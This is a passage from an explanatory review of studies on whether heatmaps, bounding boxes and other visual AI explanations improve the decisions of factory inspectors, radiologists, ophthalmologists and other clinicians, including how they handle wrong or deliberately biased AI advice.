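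Most of their mistakes were under-reliance, meaning they overruled a correct score. The score was right for 195 boards. Workers without the heatmap overruled it on 6.5% of these, or about 13 boards, compared with 1.4%, or about three, for workers with the heatmap.

Workers who saw only the score missed an average of about five defects each. They went along with fewer than one of the AI's five mistakes, so at least four of the defects they missed were on boards the AI had correctly flagged. They approved these boards despite the warning and a reference photograph, presumably because they couldn't find anything wrong. A circuit board has many small parts, and a score of 80 doesn't indicate which one to check.

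Most of the good boards they rejected had a good score. Perhaps a reflection or an oddly placed component made the worker suspicious, and a heatmap with no warm colours there would have settled the doubt.

### The same comparison with radiologists

The second experiment ran online in February and March 2024 with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had a lesion, and answered whether at least one lung lesion was visible. All the radiologists saw a score from 0 to 100, where a low score meant a lesion was likely, and 52 also saw a heatmap.

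The AI was a DenseNet121 network from the CheXlocalize study, and the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM. In that study, this combination fell furthest behind radiologists on lung lesions, so the heatmaps were not ideal for the task.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Share of lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Healthy X-rays flagged, out of 43 | about 14 | about 10 | 3 |
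| Typical time per X-ray | 10.71 s | 10.29 s | – |

Balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). The whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, as the heatmap didn't help the radiologists find more lesions. Senoner and colleagues point out that missing a lesion is more serious than ordering an unnecessary scan, so radiologists in both groups were probably cautious.

By balanced accuracy, radiologists with only the score did worse than the AI, as the factory workers had. But the result reflects less badly on the radiologists, who found about 6.3 of the seven lesions while the AI found five, and raised about 11 more false alarms. A clinic willing to do ten extra scans to find one more lesion would prefer these radiologists to the AI. They rank lower by balanced accuracy because, with 43 healthy X-rays and seven with lesions, one missed lesion counts only as much as about six false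 alarms.

### When the AI was wrong

The two experiments differ most clearly in how people treated wrong advice.

| Share of AI predictions that people overruled | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, correct predictions | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Factory workers, wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, correct predictions | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Radiologists, wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% |

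In the factory, the heatmap helped workers distinguish the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones. Radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the AI more often both when it was right (by about ten percentage points) and when it was wrong (by about seven). This improved their results because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. In their discussion, Senoner and colleagues attribute the success to experts following the AI more when it was right and overruling it more when it was wrong, but the radiologists overruled it less when it was wrong.

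Even in the factory, overruling wrong predictions contributed little. The AI made only five mistakes in each experiment, so the improvement from 86.4% to 96.9% means that the average worker corrected 4.8 of them instead of 4.3. The average radiologist corrected 2.5 instead of 2.9. The factory difference is statistically significant, while Senoner and colleagues report no test for the radiologists. The factory test accounts for variation between workers but not between mistakes, and five other mistakes by the same AI might have been much harder or easier to spot.

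### A spot that the worker can check

The task probably explains part of the difference. Faultless boards of the same type look nearly identical, and the workers had a reference photograph of one. If the heatmap marked a component, they could compare it with the same place in the photograph. When the AI raised a false alarm, the two would match and the worker could approve the board.

The heatmap may have helped with the two defects that the AI missed. A small missing component changes only a few windows, so the overall score, which is an average, can stay above 90 while the heatmap still shows the worker a small warm patch. Senoner and colleagues didn't test this, but it would help explain why workers corrected almost all of the AI's mistakes.

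A radiologist can't check a marked area this way. Healthy chests vary too much for a single reference image to work, and a faint lesion can be hard to see even for someone looking straight at it. Grad-CAM also marks whatever raised the network's score, which may not be an abnormality. Its bright areas are large compared with a small nodule, so a radiologist who finds nothing there may still wonder whether the network detected something subtle.

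To check whether their choice of heatmap method mattered, Senoner and colleagues used two other methods on the eight X-rays the AI had flagged. The average correlation with the Grad-CAM heatmaps was 0.92 for DeepLIFT and 0.63 for layer-wise relevance propagation. This suggests that another method would have marked broadly similar areas, but it doesn't show that those areas contained the lesions.

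### Pointing or explaining

Senoner and colleagues argue that heatmaps work because experts can compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge. But their comparison group wasn't shown where to look. That information alone might account for the improvement, whether or not the workers with heatmaps understood how the AI had reached its score.

Their reply to this concern is that the heatmap "does not provide more information from an AI perspective", because both groups saw the same score, but makes existing information accessible to the expert. That describes the software fairly, but the worker does receive new information, because nobody can work out where a defect is from a score of 80. A factory manager needn't care about the distinction, since the heatmap improved the work either way. It does matter to anyone who expects similar benefits from explanations that don't mark a place, or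 in tasks with no single place to mark.

Senoner and colleagues tested the idea by giving the heatmaps to people without expert knowledge. They repeated the factory task with participants recruited through Amazon's online work platform, and this time included a group without any AI.

| | No AI | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 142 | 151 | 137 |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
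| Share of defects found | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | – | 65.8% | 79.1% |

The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points, compared with 7.7 and 11.0 points for the factory workers. If heatmaps worked mainly by letting experts apply their knowledge, laypeople should have benefited much less. Anyone can compare a marked spot with a reference photograph, though, and Senoner and colleagues chose the circuit boards over the X-rays for this group for that very reason. (Half of the 861 people recruited dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or met another exclusion rule, so those who remained were probably more careful than average.)

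Even with heatmaps, the laypeople did worse than the AI alone, while 19 of the 26 factory workers with heatmaps outperformed it. Experience clearly helped with inspection, but it didn't make the heatmaps much more valuable.

### Boxes with no model behind them

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) came closer to isolating the effect of pointing to a fault. The study simulated quality control in a chocolate factory, using photographs of a mould that held 81 bars. Before each photograph, participants saw a message with the AI's verdict, either faulty or okay. They then had five seconds to decide for themselves. In half of the trials, a red bounding box also marked the supposed fault whenever the message reported one.

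The researchers used no AI but wrote the messages and placed the boxes by hand, so the boxes couldn't explain anything a model had computed. This also let them control when the advice was wrong, for instance by putting the box on an intact bar when the fault was somewhere else. Each of the two experiments had 30 participants from a university pool. The first used six kinds of fault, and the second used only fractures, which were the hardest to see.

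| Wrong decisions | Experiment 1, message only | Experiment 1, with box | Experiment 2, message only | Experiment 2, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present, box on the fault | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault present, box in the wrong place | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault present, AI says okay | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, AI says faulty | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
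| No fault, AI says okay | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. A correct box almost eliminated errors in the harder experiment. A misplaced box made people miss the fault in more than half the cases, even though the message correctly labelled the chocolate as faulty.

Eye tracking in the second experiment showed that when the box was in the wrong place, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault in 53.6% of trials, compared with 2.6 seconds and 74.9% when there was no box. Many seem to have checked the box, found an intact bar and concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm. That strategy works well when the alarm is in fact false. In those trials, the box made people about a second faster without increasing errors.

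Over all trials, the boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. These averages depend on how often the researchers misplaced the box, which they did in 10% of trials. If the effects in the second experiment stayed the same, boxes would reduce missed faults as long as fewer than about 55% of those on faulty moulds were misplaced. The effects would probably change, because people who keep finding intact bars in the box would learn to ignore it.

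A hand-drawn box can produce gains as large as those at Siemens, so the workers there could have improved without any insight into the AI's reasoning. They may also have gained something else from the heatmap. A direct test would compare the score alone, the score with a simple pointer to the suspected defect, and the score with the full heatmap. Neither study had all three groups.

Müller and colleagues also point out that if a heatmap sometimes marked a sound component on a defective board, it could have led workers away from the defect. The Siemens averages can't reveal this, because the heatmaps were right on many other boards.

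### How far the result carries

In both of Senoner and colleagues' experiments, 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, far more than these professionals normally see. Lung nodules, for example, appear on roughly one in 500 chest X-rays. Senoner and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the comparison, because both groups saw the same images, but it does affect how useful the heatmap would be in practice. Suppose 1% of 10,000 boards are defective and workers make errors at the same rates as in the experiment. With the heatmap, they would find 93 of the 100 defects instead of 82, and they would reject about 40 good boards instead of 475. Most of the benefit would come from rejecting fewer good boards. But the error rates might well change, since people who hardly ever see a defect may stop looking carefully.

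Senoner and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one type of task, visual inspection, and one type of explanation. Siemens funded part of the research, and one author's present address is EthonAI, a Zurich company that sells software to manufacturers. According to the preprint, the funders had no control over the design or analysis.

One should expect a smaller improvement in a new setting. In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2025) combined the results of many studies of classification tasks. People performed better when they had AI support with explanations, but the explanations were not the decisive reason. The type of explanation hardly mattered, while the studies' risk of bias influenced the measured effect.

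Senoner's co-author Feuerriegel later worked on *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), in which a language model wrote texts to accompany explanation pictures from seven decision scenarios. The pictures came from five explanation methods, and some were heatmaps. On five-point scales, the 128 participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher with the texts. The study didn't measure whether they made better decisions.

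Workers' ratings of an AI's explanations are a poor substitute for counting missed defects. After the Siemens experiment, workers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the AI provides clear explanations for its outputs. The average was 5.04 among those who had seen the heatmap and 4.59 among those who had seen only a number.

Truss and colleagues count the Siemens study among the few that have tested explanations with experts doing real tasks. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) presents a tool that lets inspectors adjust an anomaly heatmap and correct the outlines it suggests. The paper notes that earlier research on industrial inspection concentrated on model accuracy and paid less attention to how inspectors mark defects. It also observes that experts may agree on where a defect is but disagree about its exact boundary. A rough mark in the right place may therefore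 be enough for a worker who only has to approve or reject a board.

Another recent project put a robotic inspection cell on a working assembly line for kitchen appliances. According to *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026), the cell detected defects with about 85% accuracy, and operators looked at the component 82% less often during inspection. The researchers interpret this as a lighter visual workload, which may be right. But participants in the chocolate experiments also searched less when they had a box, and they missed more faults when the box was in the wrong place.

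## Eye screening and brain tumour grading: what a heatmap adds to the prediction

Every Siemens worker saw the AI's score, so that comparison measured what the heatmap added to the score, but not whether the workers needed the AI. Other studies compare doctors who have no AI with doctors who see a prediction and a heatmap together, so any improvement could come from the prediction alone. A study needs three conditions to separate the two effects: no AI, the prediction alone, and the prediction with a heatmap.

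Suppose doctors grade 80% of images correctly on their own, 88% with the prediction, and 87% with both the prediction and the heatmap. A study that didn't test the prediction alone would show that explainable AI raised accuracy by seven points, but not that adding the heatmap lowered it by one. If the figures were 80%, 76% and 80%, a study that didn't test doctors working alone would show a four-point gain from the heatmap, even though doctors did just as well without AI.

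### Ten ophthalmologists and a five-level scale

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes, and screening programmes look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) tested all three conditions on this task. Five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one retina fellow graded 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients on the five-level international scale (none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative). *The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software*, a study of retinopathy software in primary care, counts moderate or worse disease as grounds for referral.

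In the prediction-only condition, the ophthalmologists saw a bar chart of the network's scores for the five levels. In the third condition they also saw a heatmap made with integrated gradients. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*, each doctor read each photograph only once, in one of the conditions. This prevented a doctor's unaided grade from influencing a later grade for the same photograph.

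The table shows how well the doctors recognised moderate or worse disease, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of such cases recognised) | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) |
| Specificity (share of other cases graded below moderate) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

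At these rates, in a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have moderate or worse disease, unaided doctors would find 79 of the 100 and refer about 31 other patients unnecessarily. With the prediction, they would find about 88 and refer 35 unnecessarily. With the heatmap as well, they would find about one more patient and make five more unnecessary referrals, though both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

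Sayres and colleagues also measured how often the doctors chose exactly the right level, which they did more often when shown the prediction alone. With the heatmap added, the doctors graded diseased eyes more accurately than they did unaided (P < 0.001), but healthy eyes less accurately (P = 0.006). Sayres and colleagues conclude that for most cases the heatmap and prediction together were only as effective as the prediction alone.

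Ophthalmology 360's *More on Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, a trade report of a talk by co-author Ehsan Rahimy, gives the accuracy on diseased eyes as 48% unaided, 50% with the prediction and 62% with the heatmap added. By these figures, nearly all of the improvement would come from the heatmap. That is hard to reconcile with the published conclusion, so the figures need to be read with caution.

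The benefit also depended on expertise. According to Medical Xpress (2019), general ophthalmologists were less accurate than the network when they worked alone, but matched it with assistance. Retina specialists were already about as accurate as the network and began to exceed it when assisted.

The heatmap may have added so little partly because the bar chart was already informative. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes an eye with moderate disease that two of three unaided doctors graded as healthy. The network also rated "no retinopathy" most likely, but its chart showed some evidence for "moderate", and all three doctors who saw the chart gave the right grade. A single label would have pointed them to the wrong answer. Studies that compare heatmaps with a bare label may therefore find a larger benefit, because the label gives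 doctors less information.

### Colour on a healthy eye

The lower accuracy on healthy eyes probably has to do with how the heatmaps work. Suppose the network gives a healthy eye a 97% probability of "no retinopathy" and the baseline image 40%. If the heatmap explains the "no retinopathy" output, integrated gradients has to distribute the difference of 57 percentage points over a healthy retina, so the colour will fall on blood vessels, the optic disc or harmless specks.

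Software often rescales each heatmap so that its highest value gets the strongest colour. A pixel with an attribution of 0.0004 on a healthy eye can then look as bright as one with 0.02 on a diseased eye. Evidence of health may also appear in the same colour as a lesion.

To find early disease, an ophthalmologist looks for tiny bulges in the blood vessels. If a coloured patch draws attention to a harmless dot, the doctor may mistake it for a bulge and grade the eye as mild. Such over-grading would also explain why specificity hardly fell. In the table, a healthy eye counts as correct if its grade is below moderate, so grading it as mild lowers only the exact-level accuracy. The results fit this account but don't prove it.

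The problem matters in screening because most eyes screened are healthy. A developer could use one fixed colour scale for all patients, which would leave the heatmaps of most healthy eyes nearly blank. The developer could instead hide the heatmap when the network predicts no disease, but that would also hide it for diseased eyes that the network misses. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review, mentions another option, a switch that lets the doctor turn the assistance on and off.

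### Confidence, reading time and practice

The doctors were more confident when they saw the model's prediction than when they graded unaided, and more confident still when they also saw the heatmap, according to Modern Retina (2019). But the heatmap made grading more accurate on some eyes and less accurate on others, so higher confidence did not reliably mean better grading.

Assistance also made the doctors slower. It added 10 to 30 seconds per image in early results from nine readers, which Sayres presented at a meeting (Nale, 2018). Reading time fell in every condition during the experiment, most sharply with the heatmap, so part of the delay came from unfamiliarity. But doctors who read heatmaps faster may not have learned to disregard the colour on healthy eyes.

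### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and 25 brain scans

Gliomas are tumours that arise from the supporting cells of the brain. The most aggressive kind, glioblastoma, is grade IV. Whether a tumour is a glioblastoma or a grade II or III glioma affects whether surgeons operate aggressively, take a biopsy or wait. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to make this distinction on 25 MRI scans. Eighteen of the scans showed glioblastomas.

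The AI, a convolutional network, classified 22 of the 25 correctly. To choose among 16 heatmap methods, Jin and colleagues removed the regions each one marked and tracked the network's accuracy. SmoothGrad did best. It adds random noise to the scan many times, computes the gradient each time and averages the results.

For each scan, the neurosurgeons first gave their own grade. They then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer, and finally saw the heatmap and could change it again.

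| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Correct scans out of 25 | 20.6 | 21.9 | 22.1 |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (670 readings) | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (89 readings) | 56.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |

With the AI's prediction, neurosurgeons graded about 1.3 more scans correctly out of 25 (p = 0.002). Adding the heatmap raised this by another 0.2 scans (p = 0.35). Even with both, they were not significantly more accurate than the AI alone.

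The figure of 1.3 is probably too high. Six participants stopped early, and the average counts someone who read two scans as heavily as someone who read 25. The study's counts imply that two of the six got a third scan wrong unaided and left before seeing the prediction for it, so their accuracy appears to rise from 67% to 100% even though the AI changed none of their answers. Among the 29 participants who finished, the prediction added 0.9 correct scans and the heatmap 0.1.

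After seeing the AI's prediction, the neurosurgeons changed 44 of their 759 answers, always to match it. Thirty-six of the changes were right. The other eight were wrong, all on two glioblastomas that the AI had misclassified as lower-grade tumours. The neurosurgeons were right in 50 of 60 readings of these scans before seeing the prediction and in 42 afterwards.

The heatmap then led to 13 changes on all scans, nine right and four wrong. On the two misclassified glioblastomas it brought the number of correct readings from 42 to 43, so it repaired very little of the over-reliance. (The AI's third error may not have been one. It called the tumour a glioblastoma, and so did every neurosurgeon, but the dataset's label said otherwise. Jin and colleagues suspect that the label or the biopsy could be wrong.)

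Many of the neurosurgeons had little interest in the heatmaps. Before each heatmap appeared, they indicated whether they wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of their scans. The neurosurgeons were more likely to want a heatmap when they disagreed with the AI.

### What the glioma study could have detected

Every neurosurgeon read the same scan in all three conditions, so differences in skill and difficulty largely cancel out and small effects are easier to detect. But the heatmap always came last, after the neurosurgeons had already answered twice. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have caused anchoring, a reluctance to move away from an earlier judgement, which would hide a benefit. The order could also create a false benefit, because neurosurgeons may correct a mistake on a third look even if the heatmap is useless. A better test would show each scan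 in only one condition, as the retinopathy study did, or give some participants a third look without a heatmap.

Jin and colleagues chose their sample size to detect the effect of the prediction, and a pilot with six residents suggested that 13 participants would be enough. They report no such calculation for the heatmap, but its effect can be estimated from each participant's accuracy, which the supplement lists. The estimate is 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 2.0, or between 0.1 fewer and 0.5 more correct scans out of 25. The study would very probably have detected a heatmap effect as large as the prediction's, but it could easily have missed a real gain of one scan in 100.

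This interval is narrow because the participants rarely changed an answer after seeing the heatmap, which may be partly because they were anchored to their earlier answers. It therefore applies to heatmaps shown after a doctor has already decided twice. It reflects the variation between doctors but not between scans. With only two clear AI errors, the study can't establish whether heatmaps generally help neurosurgeons reject wrong advice.

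Later work makes it less likely that a misleading heatmap explains the small effect. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging (2025)* tested explanation methods on brain scans where researchers knew which regions should matter. SmoothGrad reliably marked the right regions, while layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM failed. Jin and colleagues used a different network, so this doesn't prove that their heatmaps were faithful. But together with their own removal test, it suggests that a fairly faithful heatmap can leave most decisions unchanged.

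### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging new result for eye screening. Its network computes a map of local evidence for early retinopathy and bases its decision on that map, much as MedicalPatchNet does for chest X-rays. When graders saw the regions with strong evidence of disease, they worked significantly faster and were more accurate on borderline cases. In the 2019 study, by contrast, assistance slowed the doctors down. Highlighting only regions with evidence of disease may also avoid some of the trouble with healthy eyes, because the map can stay blank.

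*Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration*, published in November 2025, reports a much larger improvement in predicting how much of a brain tumour the surgeon would be able to remove. Human experts had an accuracy of 0.53, and a combined human–AI approach reached 0.94. The reported comparison is between the expert, the AI and the combination, so it can't show how much of the gain, if any, came from the explanation.

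*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The review excluded another 90 articles at the full-text stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanation. In the included studies, heatmaps and other attribution methods often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear.

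*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI (2026)* estimates the value of model-guided decisions from stored images of past cases. The paper notes that even if those decisions are better, finding out whether they improve patients' outcomes would require a prospective clinical study.

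## Physicians given wrong AI advice with an explanation

One reason to show doctors an explanation is safety. If they can see what a prediction is based on, they should notice when it is based on the wrong thing. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

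Studies of working models can't test this well, because the models make too few mistakes. The glioma classifier made three errors and the lung-lesion detector made five. Radiologists did overrule slightly fewer of those five when they had heatmaps. Researchers therefore test the safety claim by planting errors themselves.

An explanation can protect a patient only if the doctor looks at it, notices that something is wrong with it, concludes that the prediction is unreliable, and then reaches the right diagnosis without the model's help.

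### Models trained to be wrong

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a test in the medical journal *JAMA*. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe difficulty in breathing. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these, so the clinicians judged each disease separately.

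According to The Hospitalist, each clinician began with two cases without AI, which established their usual accuracy, then assessed six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI cases used models that the team had deliberately biased, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. In all six AI cases, 226 clinicians saw the prediction with a heatmap on the chest X-ray, and the other 231 saw the prediction without a heatmap.

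The biased models' heatmaps highlighted features unrelated to the disease, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these heatmaps obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice.

The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the other results:

| Clinicians' accuracy | Bare prediction | Prediction and heatmap |
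|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

In 300 judgements on 100 patients, clinicians would get about 219 (73%) right on their own, 185 with the biased model, and 192 with the biased model and its heatmap. The heatmaps therefore recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost with the biased model, and Healthcare Dive reports that even this small recovery was not statistically significant.

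The heatmaps also raised clinicians' accuracy about as much with the standard model (1.5 points) as with the biased one (2.2 points). If clinicians had used them to spot faulty reasoning, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased model.

Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have. An 80-year-old with heart failure alone, for example, might also have received antibiotics for pneumonia.

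The heatmaps may have been less clear to the participants than to the researchers. A hospital physician wouldn't learn from a bright patch over a bone that the model is estimating the patient's age, but could learn it from a written explanation. Two thirds of the participants also didn't know that a model could be systematically biased by patient demographics. They were much like the people in the dog-breed experiment who weren't warned about shortcuts.

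### Boxes and comparison images

A 2024 study in *Radiology*, led by Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood of Johns Hopkins University, used explanations that are easier to read. The journal's publisher, RSNA, summarises the results in a press release, *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians from internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters of them were residents.

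Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from "ChestAId", supposedly a deep learning tool as good as an expert. The advice was right for six and wrong for two, chosen at random. The physicians opened each X-ray before seeing the advice, which they could then accept, modify or reject.

One group saw a bounding box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw an example-based explanation, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own.

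| Physicians' accuracy | Box | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

When the AI's advice was right, physicians did better with boxes than with comparison images (P < 0.001). When it was wrong, the difference was not significant (P = 0.39), but the study had too few such readings to rule out a sizeable one. A rough calculation from the counts, which ignores that each physician contributed more than one reading, gives a 95% confidence interval from 6 percentage points in favour of boxes to 11 against them. The results for individual cases were also mixed, with boxes doing worse on four of the eight cases and better on the other four. In one of the cases where boxes did worse, the AI reported pneumonia on a normal X-ray, and 6 of 28 physicians with a box got it right, compared with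 11 of 28 with a comparison image.

Three radiologists made both kinds of explanation for ChestAId, which had no AI behind it, to imitate a realistic, high-performing system. An expert had therefore placed each box, probably better than Grad-CAM would have when the advice was right, and in a plausible location when it was wrong. A real model's wrong box might be easier to reject, although the Michigan result gives little reason to expect this.

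No group read the X-rays without AI or with the AI's prediction alone, so the study compares two explanations but does not show what either adds. Physicians would have made some of the errors even without the wrong advice. Many missed a rib fracture on one X-ray even when the AI correctly reported it.

Advice without an explanation can be just as misleading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a suggested score that supposedly came from an AI. The review reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that Gaube and colleagues,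 whose X-ray cases Prinster's team reused, found that wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person.

### Simple trust

Prinster and colleagues wanted to know why boxes raised accuracy when the advice was right. They proposed a measure called simple trust, which combines how far a physician's diagnosis agrees with the advice and how quickly the physician decides:

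simple trust = percentage agreement with the advice / seconds spent on it

Disagreement counts as negative. In simplified form, a physician who fully agrees after 10 seconds scores 10, one who agrees after 25 seconds scores 4, and one who rejects the advice after 20 seconds scores −5.

Physicians showed more simple trust in advice explained with boxes than in advice explained with comparison images, whether the advice was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues interpret this as "reliance without verification" and warn that boxes could increase over-reliance.

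With wrong advice, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the difference in simple trust must come mostly from speed. Physicians spent an average of 19.6 seconds on wrong advice with a box and 23.5 seconds on wrong advice with a comparison image. Those shown a box may have checked less carefully, but inspecting one marked spot also takes less time than comparing two whole X-rays, and the simple trust measure can't distinguish a quick check from no check.

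The physicians seem not to have noticed any of this. The type of explanation had no significant effect on their confidence or on how useful they found the advice, so a hospital wouldn't detect the difference by surveying its staff.

### What the average hides

Whether boxes or comparison images are better overall depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of cases with right advice,

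expected accuracy = p × accuracy with right advice + (1 − p) × accuracy with wrong advice

In the experiment, p was 0.75:

- Boxes: 0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6 = 75.5%
- Comparison images: 0.75 × 85.3 + 0.25 × 26.1 = 70.5%

Physicians score 7.5 points higher with boxes than with comparison images when the AI's advice is right, and 2.5 points lower when it is wrong. If p is the probability that the advice is right, the two displays break even when 7.5p = 2.5(1 − p), or p = 0.25. On these estimates, comparison images would be better only if the AI were right less than a quarter of the time, and nobody would use such an AI. The estimate for wrong advice is uncertain, though. If the loss were 11 points, the largest consistent with the data, comparison images would be better whenever the AI was right less than about 59% of the time. That would still be a poor AI, so the case for boxes is fairly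 strong on average.

But an AI's errors may mostly affect particular groups of patients. Jenna Wiens, one of the Michigan researchers, gives the example of a dataset in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on it could learn that women are at lower risk, and clinicians who follow the model would repeat the error.

The Michigan figures show how an average can hide this. If a model behaved like the biased one for patients over 80, who make up 20% of admissions, and like the standard one for everyone else, clinicians shown heatmaps would be 4.4 points more accurate than without AI for the younger patients and 9.1 points less accurate for the older ones. Average accuracy would rise by 1.7 points, so a hospital that tracked only the average would conclude that the model was helping. The average would fall below that of clinicians without AI only if the model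 were biased for more than about a third of patients.

### Why doctors don't catch the error

Checking AI advice takes time, but the physicians in Prinster's study spent only about 20 seconds on it, even though they had no patients waiting. According to an editorial on the Michigan study, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, the time pressure of ordinary practice is likely to make such errors worse.

Doctors may also check less as they get used to a tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Agreement rates alone can't show whether they had learned that the AI was usually right or had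 stopped looking as hard.

A careful look may not help if the marked spot resembles disease. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans of the brain's arteries, including some scans with false AI marks. One mark was on an infundibulum, a harmless widening at the start of a small artery that can look like an aneurysm. For the falsely marked scans, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI, so expertise can protect against this kind of error, though it protected only partially in the mammogram experiment.

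The explanation also gives the physician no independent evidence, because the box and the diagnosis come from the same model and the same X-ray. A Siemens worker could compare a marked component with a photograph of a faultless board, but a physician who doubts a box around a faint shadow needs other evidence, such as a CT scan, a blood test or an earlier X-ray. People defer more readily to advice that is harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

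Even a doctor who reads the image correctly may act on wrong AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on breast images with misleading risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had put in the right diagnostic category, the residents still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

Doctors who distrust an odd heatmap can also be wrong. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) shows a tumour that the model correctly classified as malignant. Seven of eight radiologists thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven of the eight kept their original, incorrect diagnosis of a benign lesion. This is a single case, chosen because it went wrong, and the radiologists might have kept their diagnosis even without seeing the heatmap.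 But the safety claim relies on doctors rejecting predictions whose heatmaps look wrong. The CheXlocalize team found that a model can recognise catheters and pacemakers on chest X-rays almost perfectly while most of its heatmaps peak somewhere else, so a doctor who rejected every prediction with a misplaced heatmap would reject many correct ones.

### The case for explanations when the advice is right

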